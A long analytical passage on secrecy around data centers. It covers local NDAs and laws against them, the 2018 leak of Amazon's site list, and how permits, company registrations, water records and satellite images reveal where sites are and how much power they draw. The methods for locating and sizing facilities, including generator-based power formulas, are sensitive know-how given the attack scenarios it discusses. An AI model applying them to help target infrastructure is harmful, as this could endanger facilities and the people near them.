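Judging by the reasons people give, very little of the secrecy is meant to protect data centers from attack. McHugh worried about controversy, Bourgeois about losing companies to other states and Cummins about securities law. Companies told Saint Charles, Missouri, that they were worried about competitors. Stacie McDonald, the consultant who spoke to Saxena, added that developers don't want rival towns to know which properties they are considering. None of them mentioned an attacker. Amazon, Microsoft, xAI, Google, Meta and Vantage declined to answer Kainz's questions about NDAs or didn't respond, so they may have security reasons they haven't given.

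Tenants' names and engineering designs, which the agreements also protect, do matter for security, but a narrow agreement could cover both and leave officials free to discuss everything else. Havard draws roughly this line: he thinks an NDA may be necessary if a company shares proprietary information, but that land sales and tax incentives "should be out in the open."

NDAs with towns are also badly timed for security. They mainly conceal a project while the site is still a field, when there is nothing to attack. Once construction starts, McDonald said, the workers tell the whole town, and the project becomes the "worst kept secret ever." Protection against a bomber or vandal would need to begin at about that point.

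Developers can also lose a project because of secrecy. In Saint Charles, the mayor was bound by an NDA over a 440-acre proposal and pleaded with the developers for months to let him share details, but they refused. Thousands of residents campaigned against the project, the backers withdrew, and in August 2025 the city banned data center construction for a year. In Arizona, Pima County officials were under an NDA about a $3.6 billion Amazon project, so leaders of Tucson, which would have supplied the water and power, learned about it late. The city council rejected it. People in both places had other objections, and West Feliciana shows that openness doesn't make those go away. But a Tucson city councilor said the lack of engagement from the start had led to a lot of distrust.

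Local resentment of secrecy could also become a security problem. If it makes even a few residents more willing to damage a data center, secrecy has made an attempt more likely, and hiding the address won't stop people who live next to the building.

### Pledges and laws

Several large companies have promised to stop using NDAs with local governments. Saxena reports that Microsoft gave them up in March 2026, after five Wisconsin communities had signed them. Amazon followed in October, days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned the practice. OpenAI did the same in November but kept narrow protections for confidential business information. The pledges don't always cover partners or contractors, and one OpenAI project in Wisconsin is still covered by two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. Even so, Amazon evidently thinks it can keep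 its data centers secure without silencing local officials.

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills against data center NDAs, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). Business groups opposed the bills, and by late August only Delaware's had passed the legislature.

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) would stop state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that restrict public access to information about data center projects that use, or could use, 100 MW or more. Any such agreement would be "void and unenforceable", WBOC reports. The 100 MW threshold includes campuses like the one in Boyce but excludes most conventional data centers. In June 2026 the Senate passed the bill 20 to 0 and the House passed it 37 to 3. LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026) lists it as enrolled, which means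 that both chambers have approved the final text and the governor's decision comes next.

On August 18, 2026, before the Pennsylvania legislature had acted, Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order that "prohibits the use of nondisclosure agreements for data center projects" (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 2026). The ban applies to agencies under the governor's control, but not to town and county governments (Spotlight PA, 2026). Columbia Gorge News reports that the order also bars developers from using NDAs to hide basic details from the surrounding community, including where the power will come from and which company will occupy the building. Developers who don't comply can't get state approval or the sales tax exemption on their equipment.

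The occupant's name is one of the few details in these disputes with real security value. A community has a good claim to know that Amazon or Google is moving in next door. It has a much weaker claim to know the names of the dozens of companies that each rent a few racks at a colocation site, and a sensible rule would treat these tenants differently from a sole occupant.

A bill to extend the Pennsylvania ban to local governments is still in the legislature. *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development* (NCPA Staff, 2026) reports that a committee had approved it by October 1 and that it was going to the full Senate. In March 2026, a Minnesota House committee passed a bipartisan bill to limit local governments' NDAs, according to the League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements*. That bill had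 not cleared the legislature by late August. Wisconsin's bill would ban data center NDAs but keep protections for trade secrets. Brechner News' *Bills would prohibit secrecy in data center agreements* notes that a much broader proposal in Wyoming failed immediately.

Pima County took a milder approach after the fight over the Amazon project. Its supervisors voted to end any NDA on a project 90 days before a county body votes on that project. Companies can still compare sites in private, and residents get three months to read and debate the terms. The rule would have helped in Boyce, where the board voted in April and the state announced the deal in May.

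North Dakota's legislators have been arguing over how broadly to ban NDAs. Their bill would cover industrial projects of all kinds, and Governor Kelly Armstrong considers it unnecessary. News From The States' *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* describes one of his objections, which concerns the state-owned Bank of North Dakota. As first written, the bill would have let the bank promise confidentiality to a farm seeking a loan but not to an ethanol plant, because the plant is an industrial project. An amendment introduced in September 2026 would allow NDAs for information that state law already treats as confidential. That would solve the bank's problem, but in a state with an exemption like Kentucky's for prospective business locations, the same wording could let officials keep signing NDAs about where a data center might go.

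## What the 2018 leak of Amazon's locations revealed

On October 11, 2018, WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, posted an internal list of Amazon's data centers, along with a map. The release is the closest thing there is to an experiment on what happens when a large operator's secret locations become public all at once. It is an imperfect one because the list was three years old and outsiders had already found some of the sites.

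### What the document contained

The 20-page document is marked "Highly Confidential." According to WikiLeaks' *Amazon Atlas* (2018), it dates from late 2015 and covers more than 100 data centers in 15 cities and nine countries. iTnews' *AWS Sydney data centre locations leaked* puts the total at 116, just over half of them in the United States. Northern Virginia had 38.

The entries gave code names, addresses and often the landlord's name, since Amazon rented space in many of the buildings. Computer Weekly's *WikiLeaks goes public with alleged list of AWS datacentre locations* also mentions routine office material, such as shipping instructions and reminders about San Francisco's tax laws. The document listed site contacts and their phone numbers, which an impostor might find more useful than the address, although Amazon could change the phone numbers within a day, unlike the addresses.

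Amazon did not confirm that the document was genuine. Axios' *WikiLeaks outs Amazon's alleged data center locations* (2018) reported that the document listed eight earlier versions, all from August to October 2015, and that its Japanese characters had turned into question marks, probably because someone had put the file through a simpler program. Some of the contents matched what reporters already knew. iTnews knew that Amazon worked with one of the Sydney landlords on the list and had heard rumors about another.

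### VaData and Vandalay Industries

Amazon ran many of its own data centers through a subsidiary called VaData, Inc. It has also used other company names, but several of those listed in Data Center Map's *Amazon AWS*, such as Amazon Data Services, do very little to hide the connection to Amazon.

At one rented site in Virginia, Amazon went by "Vandalay Industries" on badges and in letters to the building manager. Infosecurity Magazine's *Secret Amazon Data Center Gives Nod to Seinfeld* traces the name to a television comedy, in which an unemployed man tells the unemployment office that he is about to get a job at a nonexistent latex company of that name. Axios thought this cover name was an outlier among the roughly 100 sites.

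VaData was a real company, so its name appeared on permits and other official paperwork. It hid Amazon from people who didn't know the connection, but anyone who did could search for the name and find one site after another. A separate company for each site would have hidden them better. Vandalay Industries, an invented tenant, hid Amazon from people who worked in or visited the building, and probably left few public records.

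### How much was already public

Greenpeace, the environmental group, had been looking for Amazon's data centers for years to find out how much electricity they used. It relied on air permits, which operators need to run polluting equipment such as backup generators. Greenpeace (2015) put VaData's generator permits online in May of that year, a few months before Amazon employees drew up the list that later leaked. Data Center Frontier's *Regional Data Center Clusters Power Amazon's Cloud* reports that Greenpeace had identified 23 Amazon facilities in northern Virginia. If Greenpeace and Amazon counted buildings the same way, Greenpeace had found about 60% of the 38 sites on the leaked list without an inside source.

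Outsiders knew much less about the rest of the world. Data Center Frontier's figure for Amazon's global total was "at least 30", about a quarter of the 116 on the list.

A single person could also find some of the sites. Defense One's *Why Amazon's Data Centers Are Hidden in US Spy Country* (2016) describes how the writer Ingrid Burrington searched the web for VaData and found addresses in five Virginia towns. Burrington thought some of the addresses had first appeared in municipal paperwork and were then copied onto Google Maps by software. The easiest site to find had caught fire during construction, because a news story about the fire gave the exact address. Burrington didn't expect to find all of Amazon's sites in the region, only "bits and pieces".

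WikiLeaks acknowledged that government records contained signs of the sites and that outages sometimes exposed them. The Verge's *Mapping out Amazon's invisible server empire* points out that Google Maps already labeled some of the sites and that the release got little attention at the time.

At least in Virginia, the leak therefore revealed few buildings that nobody could have found, and mainly saved people the work of finding them. Burrington had to search for sites and drive around to see them, and Greenpeace had to request and read permits, but after October 11 anyone could open the map. The list also added the sites that are hardest to find from public records, in countries where Amazon mostly rented space from other companies. Sydney was a partial exception, because landlords owned six of the eight sites there but the news for iTnews was that Amazon ran the other two itself.

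### WikiLeaks's reasons and Amazon's silence

WikiLeaks's editor-in-chief defended the release by saying, "It is important for the public to know where their data is stored." iTnews replied that WikiLeaks hadn't explained why this was important, especially as most governments require storage within the country. WikiLeaks also turned the document into a puzzle game, the Quest of Random Clues, to encourage people to research the data centers.

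The timing suggests another motive. Bids were due the next day for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and Amazon was one of the favorites. WikiLeaks mentioned the deadline in its announcement, along with complaints from IBM and Oracle that the requirements favored Amazon. ITPro Today said WikiLeaks might have been trying to influence the decision. WikiLeaks also had an old quarrel with Amazon. It had rented servers from the company in 2010, until Amazon closed the account because WikiLeaks was publishing material that it had no rights to and that might endanger people.

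Amazon declined to comment when DatacenterDynamics asked about the list, and several other publications got no reply. Silence was probably its best choice, because Amazon would have made the list more useful by confirming the addresses or correcting mistakes.

### What happened afterwards

No attack on an Amazon data center has been shown to result from the leak. The most likely candidate is Seth Pendley's plot to blow up an Amazon data center in Ashburn. According to the US Justice Department's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty to Plotting to Attack Data Centers*, Pendley sent a confidential source a list of data center addresses in February 2021, a little over two years after the leak. The department does not say where he got the list, which could have come from WikiLeaks, a commercial directory or a few hours of searching. Pendley thought the CIA and FBI used the servers. WikiLeaks had stressed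 Amazon's $600 million CIA contract, but news organizations had covered that contract for years, so Pendley could have learned of it elsewhere.

The leak can't explain the 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, because the list had no sites there.

There is no sign that Amazon moved out of the places on the list. DCD's *The Amazon factor in Virginia* reports that the company kept growing in the same counties and announced another $35 billion of investment in the state in 2023. Many of its new projects are farther south, but DCD attributes this partly to a shortage of land and power in the north. Government customers don't seem to have lost confidence in Amazon either. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) reports plans for 1.3 GW of new capacity in data centers designed for federal agencies.

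Amazon's policy also looks much the same, as it still withholds the locations of individual data centers. Amazon Web Services has since published more geographic detail about its regions, such as the country each one is in, but it presents this as help for customers who must keep data in a particular place. According to an update to DCD's story, Amazon's AI assistant Q began leaking data center locations in late 2023, so Amazon was evidently still keeping some of them secret.

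The name on the paperwork did change. Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2026), the state environmental agency's public list, includes more than 50 permits in Amazon's own name and only one in VaData's, from April 2011. Many entries include Amazon's code names for the buildings, in the same format as the one WikiLeaks quoted from the leaked document. The list doesn't show when or why the name changed. Perhaps Amazon saw no point in using VaData once its connection to Amazon was widely known, but Greenpeace had made that connection years before WikiLeaks did.

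Eight years without a successful attack is not very reassuring, because attacks on data centers are rare anyway. Suppose that the sites on the list had a combined 2% chance of a serious attack each year, and that the leak doubled it to 4% (both figures are invented). The chance of eight quiet years would have been 0.98<sup>8</sup>, or 85%, without the leak and 0.96<sup>8</sup>, or 72%, with it. A quiet period was likely either way, so it is weak evidence about whether the leak doubled the risk. It is, however, evidence against the prediction that the leak would bring a wave of attacks.

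Some kinds of harm would also be hard to see. A foreign intelligence service that used the list to choose where to recruit an insider would not disclose it, and an operator that caught a burglar with a copy might not either. Many of the Virginia sites were already easy to find, so the leak mainly shows what happens when partly secret locations become fully public.

Greenpeace used more than the leaked list to study Amazon. In February 2019, four months after the leak, Greenpeace USA (2019) defended its latest estimates of Amazon's energy use by citing VaData's permits, which it had obtained through information requests. Generator permits let Greenpeace estimate how much power a data center could use, which it could not do from an address alone.

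### More than 900 sites

A second leak, in November 2025, showed how much outsiders still didn't know. Bloomberg and SourceMaterial, an investigative website, saw internal documents about Amazon's data centers. Bloomberg's *Amazon Data Center Tally Tops 900 Amid AI Frenzy, Documents Show* (2025) reported more than 900 facilities in more than 50 countries, and SourceMaterial's *Amazon’s hidden data centres* (2025) gave the exact figure for 2023 as 924. Both reported totals, cities and energy use but did not publish a directory of addresses.

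Most of the 924 sites were rented. Transport Topics' *Amazon Data Center Count Surges Past 900 Sites*, a reprint of Bloomberg's full story, counts more than 440 colocation sites in early 2024 and more than 220 rented "edge" locations, which connect customers in big cities to Amazon's network. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company owns and operates "the majority" of its data centers. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, unless Amazon doesn't count rented space in other companies' buildings as data centers.

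Different definitions probably also explain some of the gap between the leaked and public totals in the table. The public worldwide figures for the second leak come from Baxtel and DC Byte, two companies that track data centers, and the public German figure comes from an online marketplace.

| | Public count | Leaked count | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia, first leak | 23 | 38 | 61% |
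| Worldwide, first leak | at least 30 | 116 | at least 26% |
| Worldwide, second leak | 364 or 449 | 924 | 39% or 49% |
| Germany, second leak | 4 | 50 | 8% |

Outsiders did best in northern Virginia, where Amazon builds many of its own data centers and has to apply for permits. Insider later used permits from a public records request to count 102 Amazon data centers there, including some not yet built. Outsiders did worst in Germany, and public information falls similarly short in Mumbai. Amazon's website lists three availability zones in Mumbai, each with at least one data center, but *‘Dirty Energy Empire’* (Sushmita, 2025) reports that the leaked records show 16 data centers there.

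Rented sites are hard to trace because Amazon's agreements with its landlords, at least 180 of them, are generally private. Researchers told Bloomberg that this makes it impossible to track every site Amazon uses. In a letter to the US Federal Trade Commission, a former Amazon employee gave the same explanation for the low public counts and warned that the undisclosed sites could conceal a monopoly. The commission did not open an antimonopoly investigation.

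In most of these cases, the building itself isn't secret. What stays secret is that Amazon is one of the tenants.

The rented colocation sites also tend to be small, and they supplied only about a fifth of Amazon's computing power. In 2023, all 440 together used 7.8 million megawatt-hours of electricity, an average of about 890 MW, or 2 MW per site. A conventional data center uses 10 to 25 MW. The computers at Amazon's New Carlisle campus alone can draw more power than the 440 sites' combined average in 2023.

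So the sites that stay obscure are mostly ones where an attacker could do Amazon relatively little damage. Some of its colocation sites, however, fill most or all of an enormous building, in cities such as Frankfurt and Tokyo. The other four-fifths of Amazon's computing power is mainly in large data centers that it owns or leases long-term, and operators of such buildings must deal with permit offices, county boards and power companies.

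## How permits, company records and power filings expose a site

Permit offices, county boards and power companies keep records, and in the United States anyone can read many of them online or ask for a copy. Officials publish them because neighbors have a right to object to a rezoning or to the exhaust from a generator. When the North Dakota Department of Environmental Quality sent Applied Digital a *Draft Permit to Construct* (2026) for a power plant, it explained that it had to ask for public comment before it could decide.

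### One project, from land purchase to operation

A large American project usually creates the records below, in roughly this order.

| Record | What it usually reveals | What it usually hides |
|---|---|---|
| Deed | Boundaries of the land, sale date, buyer's legal name | Parent company, purpose |
| Company registration | When the buying company was formed, who accepts its legal mail | In many states, who owns it |
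| Rezoning application | Parcels, acreage, general type of use | Future occupant, power demand |
| Tax agreement | Promised investment and jobs, dates, eventually the company's name | Equipment and layout |
| Building permit | Floor area, contractor, construction dates | Tenants, chips |
| Air permit | Operator, place, number and size of generators or turbines | How much power the site really uses |
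| Water or sewer agreement | Sites served, start date, maximum flow | Actual use, which appears only on the bills |
| Grid connection request | Megawatts wanted, and by when | Customer's name, and often the whole request |
| Utility commission case | Expected demand, new power lines and plants | Contract prices, often the customer's name |

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, left most of these records. County officials began talking to Amazon in the spring of 2023, according to Indiana Public Media (2024), but the public had no records to read for about half a year. In November, the county's redevelopment commission approved an agreement with an unknown company called Razor5. Data Center Dynamics reported that Razor5 was cleared to buy the land for $1 million and that the site covered more than 800 acres. So the site's location and approximate size were public that same month.

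The owner's name came out soon after. Hometown News Now's *Mystery Project Near New Carlisle Already Underway* reports that someone mentioned Amazon at a county council meeting in December, and that work to prepare an electrical substation had already begun. The council then rezoned almost 640 acres of farmland for industry. Its agenda vaguely described the project as "a new business-tech campus" of 914 acres, but Data Center Dynamics added that the developers needed the city to extend its water and sewer systems. Few business parks need that much land along with new pipes and a substation.

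In April 2024, the county council received tax-break papers that put the proposed investment at $11 billion, three times the cost of a battery plant that General Motors was about to build nearby. WVPE (2024), a local radio station, reported the figure while officials were still refusing to name the company. The officials named Amazon within two weeks, five months after the first record. The council approved the tax deal in August by 7 votes to 2. According to Data Center Dynamics, the deal halves Amazon's property tax for ten years and includes a further exemption that lasts 35 years.

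From then on, Amazon mostly appeared under its own name. The City of South Bend has published its wastewater agreement with Amazon Data Services, which took effect at the start of 2025, identifies three numbered building sites, and lists the NDA between the company and the city. (NDAs can themselves become public records. Reporters in Louisiana used records requests to obtain at least 54 that elected officials had signed, according to Michigan Public.) The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of Decision* (2025) approved an air permit that January and names the operator and the location.

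New records continue to appear after a site opens. When Amazon applied to add two generators and modify others, the Indiana Department of Environmental Management had to announce the application and allow 30 days for comments (*Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment*, 2026). Inspections also produce records. WVPE (2026) reported in June that Amazon had installed two generators rated at 1,600 kilowatts where its permit allowed 1,500, and that sensors in the exhaust controls had failed on four dates.

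In 2024, the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power, asked the state utility commission for special contract terms for very large customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all took part openly in the case. The public could see how fast the utility expected demand to grow, but not each company's contract.

Land records can also point to what an operator plans next. Counties record who owns land even if it sits empty for years, and an operator can't easily prevent that. Meta bought about 1,400 acres beside its 2,250-acre Hyperion campus in Louisiana without announcing the purchase, which Fortune (2026) reported as preparation for an expansion.

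### Putting the records together

A single record is rarely complete, so investigators combine records that share a detail, such as a company name, parcel, acreage or code name. For example, an air permit may give the size of a site under an unfamiliar company name, and a company registration may connect that name to a well-known parent.

Sometimes a sign at the site is enough to link a permit to the company behind it. In Fort Wayne, Indiana, the air permits for a Google data center are in the name of Hatchworks LLC. Indiana Public Media's *IDEM grants Google data center developers permits for additional emergency generators* (2026) includes a photograph of the "Google" sign outside.

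Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, already followed more than 10,000 planned power projects using public lists of plants waiting to connect to the grid. No such list exists for data centers, so its staff went through hundreds of state permit files, according to the company's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. They then checked the websites of the developers they found there, where one project in a permit could lead to another 20. They also read investor presentations, which often gave the exact capacity and timing of each phase, and searched local news for other projects in the same county, because a reporter had often attended the meeting where a developer asked for a zoning change.

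Some companies tried to stay hidden by using other names. Meta used a holding company called Wildcat LLC, and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was in the state's permit database as "Longhorn Data Center", with 312 pages of details. A false name gives little protection once someone has connected it to the real owner, because the rest of the permit application is still accurate.

Finding the first 500 sites took three people most of a summer. If that means ten weeks, each person found about 17 sites a week. That pace is slow for a vandal with only an afternoon to search, but easy for any organization with a small staff. The time per site varied widely, since many developers were advertising for tenants and a few were using shell companies.

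Business Insider mapped data centers using one type of record, the air permits for backup generators. It requested the permits from all 50 states and Washington, DC, took the location from each one and traced the applicant to its parent company. Its 2025 map had 1,240 sites. Business Insider's *See if there's a data center near you with our new interactive tracker* (2026) raised the count to 1,416 sites built or approved by the end of 2025, in 45 states and Washington, DC.

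Two companies' replies give a rough idea of how accurate Business Insider's permit search was. Equinix said it had 79 US data centers built or under construction, and Business Insider had found permits for 56 of them, or 71%. Meta said it had 28, while Business Insider had counted 38. Meta said some of the extra sites were offices, which can have generators for a few servers. The disputed sites made up only 0.2% of Business Insider's estimate of Meta's power use. So a permit search misses some data centers and includes some other buildings, but those buildings are easy to recognize by their small size.

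Once someone has located data centers through public records, others, including attackers, can reuse the results without reading the records themselves. Business Insider's 2025 map lets users enter any address and see the nearest data centers. Its whole dataset was embedded in its code, and *American Data Centers* (2025), a post on a programming blog, analyzes the data. According to UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, another tracker combines county parcel records, air permits, the federal government's registry of regulated facilities and Irish planning files, and links each entry to its source.

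Researchers can also combine records with images. For Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, Epoch AI used land use maps, gas turbine permits and images of the cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. When Epoch AI knows only the town or county and can't find the buildings in satellite images, it searches for documents and often finds the address in a permit.

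### Estimating power from generators

An air permit lists a site's backup generators and usually their ratings. Since an operator wants enough backup to keep everything running during a power cut, the generators give an upper estimate of the site's load:

*P*<sub>max</sub> = Σ (*n<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*) × *r<sub>i</sub>*

Here *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of generators of one type, *s<sub>i</sub>* is how many of those are spares, and *r<sub>i</sub>* is the rating of each.

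Take a permit that Virginia DEQ (2023) issued to Amazon. It covers 26 generators of 2,500 kilowatts, three of 1,600, one of 600, and two "transitory" ones of 2,000, which are presumably temporary. Leaving those two out gives

(26 × 2.5) + (3 × 1.6) + 0.6 = 70.4 MW

Some of the 26 large generators are probably spares, in case others fail to start. If four are spares (an invented figure), the estimate falls by 10 MW to about 60 MW. That power has to run cooling and lighting as well as computers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that an Amazon site's total peak power is 1.2 times what its computers use, which leaves about 50 MW for computers. Even if the guess about spares is wrong, the site is much larger than a conventional data center and far smaller than an AI campus.

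Estimating the total capacity of a site's generators requires their ratings as well as their number. Amazon confirmed that it had applied for permits for 911 generators at its two New Carlisle campuses, according to ABC57's *The Real Story*. They would supply about 1.4 GW at 1.5 MW each, or about 2.3 GW at 2.5 MW each. The two oversized generators that inspectors found make little difference by comparison, adding only 0.2 MW.

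QTS, a colocation company, told Business Insider that it currently used less power than such estimates, which project future use. This objection is reasonable, because an operator may install generators long before it fills the building with servers. Amazon called the method misleading because it gives a range, but giving a range seems more honest here than giving a single number.

The estimate can also be far too low, because some of the largest AI campuses have their own power plants and few or no diesel generators. Business Insider acknowledges that Hyperion and xAI's complex in Memphis look much smaller in its data than they are. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, and that this is increasingly true of the largest sites.

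But a power plant needs an air permit too. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, had used permit documents to study gas plants planned to supply data centers directly. The group counted 74 plants of at least 100 MW each, 32 of them in Texas. An operator that avoids the grid therefore replaces its grid filings with air permit records, which describe much larger equipment.

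Developers can still make a project look small at first. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* found that dozens of Texas data centers had obtained minor air permits, which require little or no public notice. Several then asked for much larger expansions, a pattern The Texas Tribune calls "small first, big later". Stargate Abilene was one of the sites that started small on paper. Bruce Buckheit, a former air enforcement chief at the US Environmental Protection Agency, said everything should have gone into one permit. A neighbor who read only the first permit would have known where the site was but had little idea how large it would get.

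Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence. Its six sources for the Abilene campus put the power at between 139 and 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

### Two disputes over water

Water records can reveal what generator permits do, because many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water. Evaporating a gallon removes roughly 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat.

Google has run data centers in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, since 2006. In 2021, *The Oregonian* asked the city how much water the data centers used. The city refused, calling the figure Google's trade secret. When the county's district attorney ordered the city to release the records, it sued the newspaper, and Google paid its legal costs. In December 2022, the city dropped the suit and released the records. They showed that Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of all the water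 the city supplied, and that its use had nearly tripled in five years.

If all that water evaporated, it carried away an average of about 100 MW of heat. The real load could have been higher, since some heat escapes without using water in cool weather, or lower, since cooling towers also drain some of their water to keep minerals from building up. The figure gives a rough idea of the size of Google's operation, which a competitor might want but which would have been of little use to an attacker, who could already find the buildings.

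The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has a large data center in Bluffdale, Utah. When *The Salt Lake Tribune* asked the city for the center's water records, the city withheld them at the agency's urging. The NSA argued that someone who knew the water use could work out the center's computing power, and from that how much intelligence the agency was collecting. In 2014, Utah's State Records Committee ordered the city to release the records.

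The NSA's reasoning is roughly right that water use indicates heat and heat indicates power. The step from power to computing is weaker, since the same power can run very different amounts of computing depending on the chips. The last step is the weakest, because even an exact figure for computing power wouldn't show how much of it the agency used, or on what. Nobody in either dispute was trying to hide a building, and the NSA had held a public groundbreaking in Bluffdale in 2011.

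### The site Applied Digital wouldn't name

Applied Digital tried to withhold the location of Delta Forge 1, a 430 MW campus. When it announced in January 2026 that it had broken ground, it described the site as being in a "strategic southern US market", according to *Applied Digital Starts Work on 430MW Data Center Campus* (Oladimeji, 2026). Chief executive Wes Cummins said he was protecting a small town that wasn't ready for "national media attention", Tom's Hardware reported, and added, "We're not trying to hide anything."

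The town was Boyce, Louisiana. That same week, on January 22, Butler (2026) reported in the local newspaper article *England negotiating with digital infrastructure firm* that independent sources had identified Applied Digital as the company behind "Project Lightning", on about 672 acres nearby. Another local outlet, Cenla Update, had already reported that the company bought the land in December. Butler also found APLD ALX-1 LLC, a company formed on January 6, in the state's register. APLD is Applied Digital's stock ticker, and ALX probably stands for Alexandria, the nearest city.

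The board negotiating the deal mostly left out the company's name. The main text of the England Economic and Industrial Development District's *Resolution No. 001-2026* (2026), introduced the day Butler's article appeared, refers only to "a Company" that builds AI facilities and is still considering other states. But the attached exhibits name Applied Digital in a note that it will provide a missing description of a road right-of-way. The resolution also created a special district for the project, and the law required the board to publish the district's boundaries, so the resolution gave the exact location. The district's surveyed acreage matched the land Applied Digital had bought, so a reader who missed the note could still have found the buyer in the sale record.

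In March, *Could Rapides Parish be home to Louisiana's next big data center project?* (Lowe, 2026) cited the land purchase, the new district and Applied Digital's job advertisements for Alexandria, including one for a director of site operations. The district's executive director confirmed that the company was improving the land and talking to a possible tenant, but said he didn't know who the tenant was.

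Nine days later, Rapides Parish Journal's *Construction at Boyce data center site along I-49* (2026) described a large white tent visible from the highway. It also gave the $26.9 million purchase price and reported that the tax assessor had reclassified the land from agricultural to industrial. The estimated parish tax on the land had risen from about $3,900 to about $300,000 a year.

None of these three articles used the name Delta Forge 1, so a reader looking for the 430 MW campus still had to connect the announcement to the land near Boyce. That wasn't difficult, because both involved the same company starting work in the South in the same month. The state confirmed the connection on May 26, according to *$3.6 billion AI data center campus planned for Rapides Parish* (Muller, 2026). Louisiana Economic Development's *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus*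 gave the state's figure for the campus as 300 MW, which is the power of the computers alone.

Local reporters located the site about four months before the official announcement, using a land sale, a company register and people who talked to them. They didn't need satellite images or an air permit. Anyone who read the Rapides Parish paper could have learned about the site. The missing name may still have kept national reporters away for a while, as Cummins said he wanted.

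### Where the records are closed

The strictest US protection covers what federal law calls critical electric infrastructure information. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees power transmission between states, can withhold engineering details, designs and studies of weak points that would help someone plan an attack on the energy system. A detailed diagram of the substation that feeds a data center could qualify, but the commission's definition excludes information that simply gives the infrastructure's general location.

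State exemptions for business negotiations come closer to hiding a site. Butler notes that the talks over Project Lightning were privileged under Louisiana law, and a Kentucky exemption kept Mason County's records closed. These exemptions work best before a company buys anything. Once it needs a rezoning, a special tax district or an air permit, officials have to hold a hearing or publish a notice, and the notice has to describe the land.

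Grid operators, which balance supply and demand across a region's power lines, keep public queues of proposed power plants but usually not of customers seeking a gigawatt of power. ERCOT, the operator for most of Texas, publishes totals for large requests but keeps individual requests confidential. This is the most serious gap for investigators because a connection request can come years before construction. Epoch AI has still been able to use announcements of new demand from MISO, a grid operator in the central United States, and a cooperative's records in Mason County, Kentucky, revealed a 2.2 GW customer without naming it. An unnamed customer that large in a rural county is not hard to match with the only developer buying thousands of acres.

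The European Union collects more information about data centers than the United States but publishes less of it. A 2023 directive requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use to a European database every year. The European Commission publishes totals for each country and for the EU as a whole but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential, so researchers can't use the database to find a building or compare two of them. They can still use national records, which in Ireland include local planning registers and industrial emissions licenses, according to UnGovr.

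Closed records therefore mostly hide a new site's details, or the site itself for a few months while the company is still choosing land. More stays hidden where governments don't put their permits online. Epoch AI says that local governments vary in whether they publish permits, and that without them it can't see as clearly what a site will become, especially before construction starts.

Colocation tenants can keep their names out of most of these records without any exemption, because the deed, zoning approval and generator permit are usually in the landlord's name.

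## What satellite and thermal images show, and what they miss

Even if an operator keeps its paperwork private, it can't stop anyone from looking at the site from above. Most overhead images of data centers are electro-optical. Satellites make them from reflected sunlight, and they look much like photographs.

### Resolution and price

An image's resolution is the width of the patch of ground that one pixel covers. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days at a resolution of 10 meters, and anyone can download the pictures for free. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell pictures with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better, which means at least 400 of their pixels cover the same ground as one Sentinel-2 pixel.

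A 100,000-square-meter building fills about 1,000 Sentinel-2 pixels, enough to see land clearing and roof construction. A cooling fan 5.5 meters across is smaller than one of those pixels. The fan is 11 pixels wide in an image with 50-centimeter resolution and about 18 pixels wide at 30 centimeters.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of two large sites, puts the price of commercial satellite images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. A recent, sharp image of one site costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Google Earth shows many places in fine detail for free, but users can't choose the date. A vandal who knows where a data center is can often get a clear view of it for free in an afternoon.

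High-resolution images are also much less frequent than free ones. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page about Google's AI campus in Nebraska, lists five high-resolution images, the latest from May 2026. Clouds can spoil an image at any resolution. Sellers can also withhold images, as they did for the region of the 2026 conflict between Iran and the United States, according to The Space Review.

Community groups have started to use these images too. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026) was a public webinar whose presenters included a co-director of a North Carolina environmental justice group.

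### Telling a data center from a warehouse

A data center and a warehouse can look much the same from above, both very large with flat, pale roofs. They differ mostly in what stands around them. The Federation of American Scientists advises that if only trucks and loading areas are visible along the edges, the building is probably a warehouse.

| Equipment | How it looks from above | What a warehouse usually has |
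|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Blocks in clusters, with large round fan openings | A few small air-conditioning units on the roof |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes like shipping containers, with grids of small fans | The same few small units |
| Backup generators | Rows of plain rectangles without fans, close to the walls | One generator or none |
| Substation | A gray slab with transformers, metal frames and power lines | An ordinary connection to the local grid |

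Analysts look for these signs in combination because none is conclusive alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, cites a US government survey that found cooling towers at 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 200,000 square feet, but at only 3% of smaller ones. A cooling tower beside a very large building is therefore weak evidence of a data center, while a cluster of towers beside a small building is much stronger evidence.

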